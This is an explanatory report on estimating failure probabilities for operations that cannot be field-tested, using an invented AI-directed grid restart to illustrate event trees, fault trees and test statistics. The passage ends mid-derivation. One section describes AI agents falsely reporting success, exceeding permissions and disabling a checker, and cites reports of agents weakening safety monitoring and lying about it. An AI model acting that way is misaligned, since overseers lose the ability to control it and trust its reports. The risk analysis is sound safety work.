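# Estimating the chance of failure in multi-step AI-enabled operations that cannot be field-tested

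## Operations that cannot be tested, and what a failure estimate says

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a way of estimating the chance of an accident. The analyst lists the sequences of events that could lead to the accident, finds a probability for each part of each sequence, and combines them. Engineers use PRA mostly for accidents too rare to count, such as a reactor core melting or the loss of a spacecraft with its crew. It also suits operations that nobody can try out beforehand, including those in which AI systems choose or carry out some steps. Before such an operation begins, someone still has to judge how likely it is to fail.

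### What makes an operation untestable

An operation cannot be field-tested when nobody can carry out all of it under real conditions before it has to succeed. This happens for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same operation.

Sometimes a full test of an operation would be the operation itself. The Space Shuttle first flew to orbit in April 1981 with two astronauts on board. No uncrewed orbital flight came before it, so the first full test was also the first crewed mission.

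In other cases, the test would cause the harm at issue. Most power plants need electricity from the grid to run the pumps, fans and controls that start them. After a widespread blackout, the grid therefore depends on a few plants that can start without outside power, an ability that the US Department of Energy (2019) calls black start. A full rehearsal of a restart would require a blackout. In 2018, nine companies that run parts of the American grid told staff of FERC, the US energy regulator, that even a partial rehearsal is difficult. To send power from the first plant to the second, a company must switch off part of the transmission network, which sometimes cuts off customers' power. Owners of the second plant also worry about damage for which nobody would compensate them.

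A test can also alert an opponent. Before the United States tried to rescue its hostages from Tehran in April 1980, the rescue units trained mostly apart, partly to keep the plan secret, and never rehearsed the whole mission together. Testing a disarming strike, which is meant to destroy another country's nuclear weapons before it can fire them, could likewise alert that country.

Finally, an operation may be needed only once, or so rarely that no two cases start from the same conditions. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power after a runaway rise in voltage. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the event as the first of its kind. The operators who restarted the two grids that afternoon therefore had no earlier case to follow.

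### The evidence that remains

Without a field test, an estimate has to rely on indirect sources: tests of the parts, rehearsals, simulations, records of similar operations, and judgement. Grid restarts show how much each source can contribute.

Tests of individual parts provide the firmest evidence, but they cover the least of the operation. At the time of the FERC study, American rules required the owner of a black-start plant to show, at least once every three years, that the plant could start while cut off from the grid and energise a bus, the substation conductor to which the lines connect. The required test did not include energising the next plant in the plan, the step that a black-start unit failed to complete in South Australia on 28 September 2016. Some of the nine companies test that step in places where they can isolate the route without cutting off many customers. One company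 sent power along the entire route but stopped short of the second plant because that plant's owner would not consent.

Rehearsals and simulations can cover more of an operation, but they depend on a model. Grid operators practise restarts in drills, and engineers calculate how voltage and frequency would behave as each line and motor comes on. According to the same study, companies that used measurements from the real network in their models appeared to have more accurate ones, but some companies made no field measurements specifically to check their inputs. Most companies that had run the longer tests corrected their models because of what they learned.

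Similar past operations supply the only evidence about how the whole operation will perform. The Iberian restart began at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, with the black start of hydropower plants, and Balkan Green Energy News reported that Portugal's transmission grid was back at 00:22 and Spain's at 4:00. Drawing on the official investigation, heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the restart succeeded although some black-start units failed to start and several network operators and large customers had trouble communicating. The investigators addressed these problems in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), with recommendations on black-start capability, testing and communication. An estimate for the next restart has to reflect both that parts failed at a rate that should worry a planner and that the operation succeeded anyway, which a count of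 one success in one attempt cannot do.

Estimators have to use judgement where evidence is missing, and also where the evidence looks solid. Someone has to decide whether a grid restart led by hydropower in Spain resembles one led by gas turbines elsewhere, and whether a drill in a quiet control room resembles a real restart.

### Three questions

The standard account of how to turn such material into an estimate comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their definition, answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answer takes the form of a list in which each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x* that it would do, and the risk is the whole list:

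R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

They rejected the common formula "probability times consequence" because multiplying removes the distinction between a rare catastrophe and a frequent small loss. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths and the certainty of one death have the same product, but few people would regard them as the same risk.

Critics of reactor studies had objected that no such list is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a last line, "other", for every scenario that nobody had thought of, and giving it a probability like the rest. They estimated that probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, using the fact that no such scenario had yet occurred in all the years of operation. This works better for reactors, which have hundreds of reactor-years of experience to draw on, than for an operation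 that has never run and therefore has no operating record.

Decision-makers often want only one figure from the list, the probability that a system or procedure fails within a given time. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell notes in an essay for the Hoover Institution (2025) that risk can simply mean this probability. The figure still depends on all three questions, because someone must first decide which consequences count as failure.

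The tools are older than the definition. According to NASA (2018), engineers at Boeing and Bell Labs devised the fault tree around 1960 to assess launch systems for nuclear weapons. A fault tree is a diagram that works back from one failure to the combinations of smaller failures that cause it. NASA tried early versions of PRA on the Apollo programme, found the estimated risk too high to believe, and dropped the method. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for NASA Managers and Practitioners* (Stamatelatos, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2002) introduces its version of this story with "legend has it". PRA was first used on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study combined fault trees with event trees, diagrams that start from one event and branch into success and failure at each step or safeguard. Its figures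 drew heavy criticism, but the nuclear industry kept refining the method, and NASA took it up again after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to *Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, NASA now uses it to estimate the chance of losing a mission or a crew.

Analysts have only recently adapted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, set out a version for general-purpose AI systems and explained why classical PRA fits them badly. Analysts cannot divide a neural network into parts with known or modelled failure rates, as they can divide a power network into generators, lines and breakers. A neural network's behaviour can also change with retraining or a new release. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, add that classical PRA assumes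 analysts can specify most failures in advance, while language models can fail in ways that conceal the error. They found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling.

Both papers address harms to society from systems that can do almost anything. An AI system with one bounded task is easier to assess, because analysts can list its possible actions and count its errors on test problems. But two of the difficulties remain. An update can make an earlier error count obsolete, and a checker may miss an error that looks like a correct answer.

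### The grid example

The calculations in this report all use one invented case. A regional grid has lost all power, and an AI system directs the restart. It orders 200 switching actions, such as closing a breaker to energise a line, connecting a generator, or restoring supply to a district. Before each action takes effect, a second AI system checks it, and a human operator then approves or stops it.

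| Starting figure (invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Switching actions in the restart | 200 |
| Actions in which the first AI errs | 1 in 100 |
| Errors that the second AI misses | 1 in 10 |
| Remaining errors that the human approver misses | 1 in 10 |

Nobody measured these figures. They are round so that a reader can follow the arithmetic, and they describe no real grid or product.

Failure means that the restart collapses, or that people or equipment are harmed during it. An operator might connect two live sections whose voltages are out of step and wreck a generator, or restore more demand than the few running plants can carry, so that they shut down and the region loses power again. A restart that only runs late counts as a success. This definition is contestable, since a long outage also endangers people, and a planner who wanted to count a restart of more than 24 hours as a failure would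 need a different estimate. The simplest calculation also assumes that every error that gets past both checks leads to failure, although a real grid would survive some of them.

### What the number means

Every error figure in the table is a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a step or safeguard fails when it is called on. Other equipment fails over time, and its natural measure is a rate per hour. The guide by Stamatelatos and colleagues treats the two separately. An emergency generator needs both, since it may fail to start or break down while running. Converting a rate to a probability requires a duration. If λ is a constant rate per hour and *t* is the number of hours, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − e^(−λt). At one failure per 1,000 hours, that is 0.1% over one hour and 1.6% over a 16-hour restart. Copying "1 in 1,000" from a table of hourly rates into a list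 of switching actions would therefore produce a meaningless figure.

Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides uncertainty into aleatory (chance variation) and epistemic (lack of knowledge). Suppose the first AI's error rate is known to be exactly 1 in 100 and its errors are independent. Over 200 actions it would make two errors on average, but it would make none in about 13% of restarts and four or more in about 14%. Further study of the system would not reduce this chance variation. Uncertainty about whether the true rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 50 would come from lack of knowledge, and more testing could reveal the answer.

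The NRC divides lack of knowledge into three types. In the grid example, doubt about the 1 in 100 is *parameter* uncertainty. Doubt about whether the human catches errors independently of the second AI is *model* uncertainty. The possibility that the restart could fail in a way the analysis omits is *completeness* uncertainty. An event tree represents chance variation well because its branches are the different ways events could unfold, but it has no branches for the possibilities it leaves out.

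Giving a one-off operation a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure describes what an analyst knows about it. Nobody has restarted this grid 1,000 times and seen one collapse. Kaplan and Garrick call a measure of someone's state of knowledge a *probability*, and reserve *frequency* for the result of repeated trials. They use frequency to give probability a fixed scale. Suppose a blindfolded person draws one coupon from a well-mixed basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. An analyst who puts the chance of failure at 1 in 1,000 means that the evidence supports as much confidence that the operation will fail as that the person will draw coupon number 1.

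Such a number can change while the grid stays the same, and it depends on what evidence the person making the estimate has. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who would have called it safe to reach into his mailbox because he did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. They insisted that this does not make probability a matter of taste, since two rational people with the same evidence ought to reach the same figure. That standard is sound, but we can infer little from it about how closely real experts agree.

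The same figure can also reflect very different knowledge. One analyst may be sure that the restart would fail once in every 1,000 runs, on average, if it could be repeated many thousands of times. Another may think that long-run frequency is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 19 in 10,000. Both should put the chance of failure for a single restart at 1 in 1,000, because the second analyst's two possibilities average to that. But a good programme of tests could cut the second analyst's figure to a tenth or nearly double it, while the first analyst's would not change. Kaplan and Garrick therefore wanted analysts to report the whole spread of possible frequencies. Wisakanto and colleagues, writing about systems with little or no failure history, recommend coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of single values.

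A successful operation also does little to show which forecaster was right. Suppose one forecaster put the chance of failure at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10, and the restart succeeds. The first gave success a probability of 0.999 and the second 0.9, so the success favours the first by a factor of only 1.11. But a failure would have favoured the second by a factor of 100.

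## Mapping the steps, the safeguards and the ways to fail

Before giving any failure a probability, an analyst has to work out what could go wrong and which safeguards could stop it. PRA has a standard order for this work. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications* (Cross and Youngblood, 2018) sets it out for oil and gas drilling, and the same order suits a grid restart equally well. The guide describes the steps as a single pass for simplicity, but in practice analysts keep returning to earlier steps and revising them.

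### From the end state to the event tree

The analyst starts by defining the end states, the outcomes that the study will count. These depend on the decision the study is meant to inform. For example, when oil or gas enters a well during drilling, a study of the chance of an accident can count the well as safe once the main safety valves have sealed it. A study of how much oil would escape has to include later attempts to stop the flow, such as capping the well or drilling a relief well. In the grid example, the end states are a completed restart, however late, and a restart that collapses or harms people or equipment.

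Next the analyst lists the starting events (called initiating events in PRA guides), which are disturbances that people or equipment must respond to. Analysts find some in hazard reviews and records of earlier incidents, and others by asking what could push each important quantity, such as voltage, out of its normal range. Starting events that need the same response can share one diagram. During a grid restart, the first AI might order a wrong action, a running generator might shut down, a line might short-circuit when operators energise it, or the control room might lose contact with a substation. The grid example's starting figures cover only the AI's errors, so the calculation leaves out the other kinds of starting event.

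Everyday disturbances belong on the list too. Before the Reactor Safety Study, safety engineers had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe. As Cross and Youngblood recount, the study traced most of the risk to much more ordinary disturbances, which were less severe but happened so often that the backup systems had to be very reliable.

The analyst then draws an event tree for each starting event or group of similar ones, usually with the safeguards in the order they act. The table below shows the tree for one switching action, with one path in each row.

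| First AI's order | Second AI's check | Human approval | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | – | – | Correct action | 0.99 |
| Wrong | Catches the error | – | Error stopped | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| Wrong | Misses it | Catches the error | Error stopped | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0009 |
| Wrong | Misses it | Misses it | Wrong action reaches the grid | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 |

The four probabilities add up to 1. Only the last path leads to failure, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 for each action, or about 2% over all 200 if the actions are independent.

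A dash marks a branch the analyst left out because it could not change the result. Cross and Youngblood also leave out such branches in a worked example with a main system, two backup systems that must both work, and a crew. A disturbance occurs 0.1 times per unit of time, the main system fails to handle it with probability 0.02, and one of the backups then fails with probability 0.03. That path has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.00006 per unit of time. It omits the other backup and the crew because neither could help after that backup failed.

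Every probability in an event tree is conditional on the path that leads to it. The human approver's 1 in 10 therefore applies only to errors the second AI has missed. Those errors may be harder to spot than most, so a planner who tested the approver on a random sample of the first AI's errors would be measuring a different probability.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

An event tree shows that a safeguard failed but not why. Most safeguards have not failed often enough for analysts to estimate the chance of failure directly. Analysts therefore draw a fault tree for each branch and extend it down to basic events, which are failures for which they have data.

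Gates connect the failures. Under an OR gate, any one failure is enough to cause the failure above it. Under an AND gate, all of them have to happen. If the failures are independent, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formulas are:

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For small probabilities, the OR formula gives nearly the same result as adding. Two failures with a probability of 0.001 each have a combined probability of 0.001999. But two failures with a probability of 0.5 each have a combined probability of 0.75, while adding would give 1, or certainty. The AND formula can quickly produce tiny numbers. In Cross and Youngblood's example, three valves that each fail once in 1,000 demands all fail together once in a billion demands. A planner should distrust such a figure, since one shared cause could disable all three.

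The same basic event often appears in several places in a fault tree. Analysts use Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and" and "or", to reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the main failure, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed.

Cross and Youngblood reduce the fault tree for one of a well's safety valves to eight minimal cut sets. Two control units can close the valve, and the driller can switch to the standby unit if the operating one fails. Five of the cut sets contain a single event: a leak in either of two connecting valves, a failure of the safety valve itself, pressure above its design limit, or a shared fault that disables both control units. The other three each include failure of the operating unit, which is the only event the standby unit protects against.

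The grid example can be reduced in the same way once the tree includes some causes. Suppose the first AI orders a wrong action either because it reasons badly (R) or because the control room's network map shows a breaker in the wrong position (D). The second AI misses the error because it misjudges the order (J) or because it uses the same wrong map (D). The human approver misses it through inattention (H) or because the screen shows that map too (D). A wrong action then reaches the grid if:

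(R or D) and (J or D) and (H or D)

Multiplying this out gives eight combinations. Seven of them contain D, which is enough by itself, so the minimal cut sets are {D} and {R, J, H}. One wrong entry in the map can defeat both checks after the first AI, even though they appear independent in the event tree.

### When an AI system carries out a step

Analysts cannot divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates, so a fault tree usually stops at "the AI orders a wrong action", and the analyst has to find a failure rate for the whole model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) attributes this difficulty to developers fitting a model's internal values to data instead of assembling parts that people designed and can interpret.

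An AI system can also fail without any part breaking. The order can be wrong even when the servers are running and the data are arriving. Equipment alarms don't detect this, so someone or something has to check the order itself.

The AI may also report success after failing. If it reports that a breaker has closed when the breaker is still open, it will base its next orders on wrong information about the grid, and anyone following the event tree will believe the restart is on the success branch. The analyst can add a branch for false reports, and the planner can add a safeguard, such as a position sensor whose readings the AI cannot alter.

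The AI may also take a route that nobody listed. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that AI systems can create failure paths that standard event-sequence diagrams do not contain. For example, an AI told to restore a hospital's power quickly might send it through a line that a repair crew is working on. The tree does not include this action because it only has branches for planned ones.

Finally, the AI may exceed its permissions. With enough access, it could change the settings of protective equipment or switch off the second AI's check. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.1 and 0.1 assumes that every order passes through both checks, so the result does not apply to actions that bypass them.

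AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, have already failed in some of these ways. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. These cases justify adding branches for unauthorised actions and false reports, but a failure rate can't be calculated from them unless the developer also publishes how many tasks its agents attempted.

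Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish two sources of harm. *Incompetence-based* hazards arise when a system fails at something people want, and *competence-based* hazards arise when it succeeds at something they do not want. The researchers consider competence-based hazards harder to predict, because testing whether the system did its task correctly may not reveal them. An error rate of 1 in 100 on test problems would mostly measure incompetence, so it would help little in estimating how often the AI might restore power quickly by a forbidden route.

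### Finding the hazards

Analysts have several methods for identifying what belongs in the trees. One is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they go through a system component by component and record how each could fail, how the failure would affect the rest of the system, how anyone would notice it, and what would limit the damage. This works well for the breakers, servers and communication links in a grid restart. It works less well for the AI, because analysts can't identify its failure modes from a list of its parts.

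A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the intended behaviour of the system. A facilitator leads a group of specialists through the system one section at a time, combining guide words such as "high" and "low" with quantities such as flow or pressure to describe possible deviations. The group then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation. In a restart, the group might trace "high voltage" at a substation to an overloaded regulator or to a long line with too few customers connected. Nothing has broken in the second case, so FMEA might miss it. HAZOP depends on a detailed description of what should happen, which is easier to write for a voltage than for an AI's decisions.

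Cross and Youngblood value both methods because they help analysts be complete, which is perhaps the most critical issue in risk modelling. But both are poor at finding accidents that need several failures at once. Even in a moderately complex system, people cannot follow all the combinations of failures without a model and a computer. Fault trees and event trees help with this.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, looks for unsafe control actions instead of broken parts. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back. Then they consider four ways in which each control action could be unsafe:

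| Unsafe control action | Example in the grid restart |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a necessary order | No one connects customers to a lightly loaded line, and its voltage climbs |
| Someone gives a harmful order | The AI connects two live sections whose voltages are out of step |
| An order comes too early, too late or out of sequence | The AI restores a district before the generator meant to supply it is running |
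| An action stops too soon or lasts too long | The AI keeps raising a generator's output after it matches demand |

In the last step, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. For example, a sensor reading might arrive late, or two controllers might give conflicting orders.

The first row of the table shows a failure that the event tree for the grid example leaves out. If the human approver wrongly blocks a correct order to connect customers, the voltage could climb just as it would if the AI had never given the order. The tree treats every correct order as safe, and the starting figures include no rate for such false alarms.

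In their *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and John Thomas report that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios that those methods found and many more. Many of the extra scenarios involved software or happened without any part failing. These claims come from STPA's developers, but they fit the way the method works. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so a planner who needs a number still has to put its findings into a PRA or another quantitative model.

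### Leveson's objection to chains of events

Leveson has a deeper objection to PRA. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that a chain of events is a poor model of many accidents, because they can happen while every component works as specified. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, they probably produced a brief signal in the touchdown sensors. Engineers knew this could happen, and it did not mean the legs had failed. But the software apparently treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

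She also objects that analysts have to choose where a chain begins and which events to include. They can easily leave out conditions with no clear starting moment, such as pressure to cut costs, even though these may weaken several safeguards together.

PRA practitioners can answer some of this. Cross and Youngblood include software errors, human actions and environmental conditions among the basic events of a fault tree, and they expect analysts to start from the findings of methods such as HAZOP. In *Context in the Risk Assessment of Digital Systems* (1999), Chris Garrett and George Apostolakis agreed that software fails when it encounters a situation its design does not handle, rather than at random as a worn pump might. Analysts should therefore look for such situations and estimate how likely they are to arise. Practitioners also point out that a manager with a limited budget needs to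 know which of many possible accidents matter most, and by how much.

This answer works once someone has identified the dangerous situation. An analyst who knew about the lander's leg signal could have put it in a fault tree, but could also have had the software corrected. Leveson's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that a finished tree is complete than against using the tree to compare dangers that analysts have already found, by STPA or otherwise.

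### Adapting PRA to general-purpose AI

Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, PRA for AI, replaces the list of components with a list of the system's characteristics. Assessors choose how detailed the assessment will be, then work through four categories: what the system can do, what it knows, which access and surroundings allow it to act, and which areas of life it could harm. For each characteristic, they imagine the highest level the system might plausibly reach, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. For the restart AI, they might ask what it could do with the widest access it could gain to the control network.

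Assessors turn each serious possibility into a scenario, a chain of steps from the AI to the harm. They can trace the chain forward, as in an event tree, or backward from the harm, as in a fault tree. They look for harm from the AI's competence and from its incompetence, and in more thorough assessments they also examine how pairs of characteristics might combine.

The assessors then rate each scenario's severity on a six-level scale and its likelihood on a nine-level scale, which runs from 1 in 10 or higher down to less than 1 in a trillion. They can estimate likelihood by breaking the scenario into conditional steps: the chance that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse leads to harm. They record their evidence and assumptions at each step. In a team, members first estimate separately and then discuss any large differences. If they still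 disagree, the team keeps the highest estimate to avoid understating the risk.

A standard table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the final report card gives the highest level found for each group of characteristics. This helps a regulator find the worst dangers, but it does not give a planner the total chance of failure. Ten separate scenarios, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance, would receive the same level as one such scenario of equal severity, although together they make failure about ten times as likely.

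Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The workbook they published was an early version, still in its first user tests. The project's web page, *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, acknowledges that the ready-made categories and examples could narrow what assessors think of, and that rapid progress in AI could soon make an assessment outdated.

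### What the field has not settled

Jackson and colleagues drew their list of open problems partly from a workshop with 22 experts. Several of these problems also affect a bounded task such as a grid restart.

Experts disagree about which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. The candidates include event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each event depends on others. If two teams model the same danger with different diagrams, their results are hard to compare.

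Most current models also assume that their inputs are independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI that is good at one step is often good at the others. Modelling these connections quickly becomes laborious as inputs are added, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Workshop participants doubted that more detail would help when the data are poor, since a more elaborate model may look more accurate without being so. They also warned that a model covering only some scenarios may give only a lower limit on the risk.

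A tree also reflects only the evidence available when it was last updated. Participants generally favoured revising a model whenever important evidence changes, rather than only on fixed dates. In the grid example, a new version of either AI would be such a change.

Checking such models against reality is harder still, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model in controlled trials and checking whether its conclusions hold under reasonable changes to the inputs. They also report growing support for using several models side by side, since models that give different estimates of the total risk may still show that the same changes would reduce it. Two analysts might put the chance of a failed restart at 1% and 5%, yet both conclude that giving the human approver a separate map of the grid would help more than adding a third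 AI.

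## What tests of the parts can show

Every branch of an event tree needs a probability. For equipment and software, the most direct way to estimate it is to run the part many times and count the failures. This works well when failures are common. If the first AI in the grid example makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 practice orders, a 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. But planners add safeguards to make failures rare, so a test may end without any. The analyst then has to work out how low a failure rate that result can support.

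### The rule of three

A failure-free test is a series of trials in which nothing fails. It cannot show that the failure rate is zero, but it does set an upper limit. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. By convention, analysts rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The remaining rates satisfy:

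(1 − p)^n ≥ 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so taking logarithms gives:

p ≤ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

When n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were above this limit, n trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the analyst believed before the test.

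In the grid example, 1 in 10,000 actions is wrong and gets past both checks. Supporting that figure directly would take about 30,000 practice orders with no wrong action reaching the simulated grid. At 30 seconds per order, the human approver would need 250 hours to review them. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would still allow a 2% chance of failure over the 200 actions of a restart. To limit that chance to 1 in 1,000, a planner would need a rate of 1 in 200,000 per action, which would take about 600,000 practice orders with no wrong action getting through.

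A system that barely meets the target will probably fail such a test. With a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of completing 30,000 orders without a failure is 5%. For a 90% chance of passing, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. The team also can't correct the fault and keep the earlier trials, because the correction may have introduced a new fault.

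The rule also helps in interpreting reports of AI tests that found no failures. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a version of OpenAI's o4-mini produced no case of misgrading in 2,800 runs, which supports a misgrading rate of at most about 1 in 930. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites this as an example of a test that found no failures.

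### The cost of very low rates

Aircraft makers aim for catastrophic failure rates of about one in a billion per flight hour. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains the figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If designers want no catastrophic failure in that time, the overall rate must be no more than about one in 10 million per hour. Divided equally among 100 possible causes, that allows each cause a rate of about one in a billion per hour.

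Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is:

10 hours / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

Testers running one copy would therefore wait 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

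Software developers had hoped to shorten the wait by fixing each fault as it appeared and projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same pattern in a command and control system. Total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th.

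Slow operations are easier to test. An aircraft's flight computer may handle 10 inputs a second, or 360,000 in a 10-hour flight, while the grid restart has only 200 orders. A simulator that could test one order a second would complete the 600,000 clean orders in a week, but only if the tests left out the human approver. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can measure very low failure rates in a slow system if they can run it much faster than real time.

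Some simple safeguards can be tested on every possible input. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated set-up at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that rate, a 32-core computer could cover all 134 million input combinations of a program that reads three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags within a day. An interlock that stops anyone connecting two out-of-step sections of the grid might be simple enough to test this way, but an AI that reads the state of the whole network has far too many possible inputs.

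As computing became cheaper, engineers became able to simulate very large numbers of tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that more therefore depended on whether the test equipment and the method of judging each result were trustworthy. For example, if the program that judges the simulated restarts uses the same wrong network map as the AI, it will pass the resulting mistakes however many tests it runs.

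Rushby writes that random testing can in practice show a chance of failure no lower than about 1 in 10,000, and only if each kind of input appears as often in the tests as it would in real operation. Others had attributed similar limits to Littlewood and Strigini, who replied that they had never set one and that no single limit could apply to every system. Their answer fits the arithmetic better, because the limit depends on how many realistic trials the tester can run.

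### Adding what the analyst already believes

The rule of three ignores everything the analyst knew before the test. Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a spread of possible failure rates and revises it after the test. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is:

P = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

The numbers a and b describe the analyst's belief before the test. An analyst who treats all failure rates as equally likely sets a = 1 and b = 0, which reduces the formula to t₀ / (t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours then has a 50:50 chance of running for another 1,000.

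If we count orders instead of hours, 30,000 practice orders without a failure would give a 99.3% chance that the next 200 all succeed. The 0.7% chance of failure is lower than the 2% from the rule of three because it averages over all possible failure rates, while the rule gives a cautious upper limit.

A short test can do little to justify a very strong claim. Littlewood and Strigini considered a system that had run for 1,000 hours without failing, and asked what an analyst would need to believe to conclude that it had a 50% chance of running for another million hours. In one of their examples, the analyst had to believe before the test that the system had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so nearly all the confidence came from the prior belief.

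Few engineers could express their beliefs about a failure rate as a complete probability distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one limited statement from the analyst, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". The analyst then calculates with the most pessimistic distribution that fits the statement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

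Before any test, the most pessimistic spread gives the remaining 10% to a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next order is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%. A single clean trial rules out a system that always fails. After n clean trials, the most pessimistic spread puts the 10% on a failure rate a little above 1/n, which is high enough to do harm but low enough to have escaped notice. For this 90% belief, the chance of failure on the next order is then at most about 0.0001 + 0.039/n. After 1,000 clean trials this limit is 1.4 in 10,000, or 3.8 in 10,000 if the analyst started with only 50% confidence. The rule of three gives a limit of 30 in 10,000. More testing cannot bring the analyst's limit below 1 in 10,000, because the analyst made no claim about lower rates.

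The result is therefore only as good as the reason for being 90% sure. One possible reason is the developer's record. If n earlier products all met their targets and the analyst began with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, eight successes in eight attempts would justify 90%, but only if the new product resembled the earlier ones. AI developers change their models and training methods quickly, so a record of eight comparable products would be hard to assemble.

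For very simple software, the analyst can instead estimate the chance that it contains no faults. Rushby shows that the probability of failure is then no higher than the probability that the software has a fault, since fault-free software never fails and faulty software can at worst fail every time. Mathematical proofs about a small interlock could support such an estimate. The approach doesn't help with the first AI, which is known to make mistakes.

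### From the parts to the whole

Testers often cannot run the whole system, but they can run its parts. Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo (2020) worked out what failure-free tests of components can show about a complete system, without assuming that the components fail independently of one another. They published the method in *A Conservative Confidence Bound for the Probability of Failure on Demand of a Software-Based System...*

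Suppose a switching action needs a command server, a communication link and a breaker controller, and fails if any one of them fails. Testers run them n₁, n₂ and n₃ times without a failure. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, their failure rates satisfy, with 95% confidence:

n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ ≤ 3

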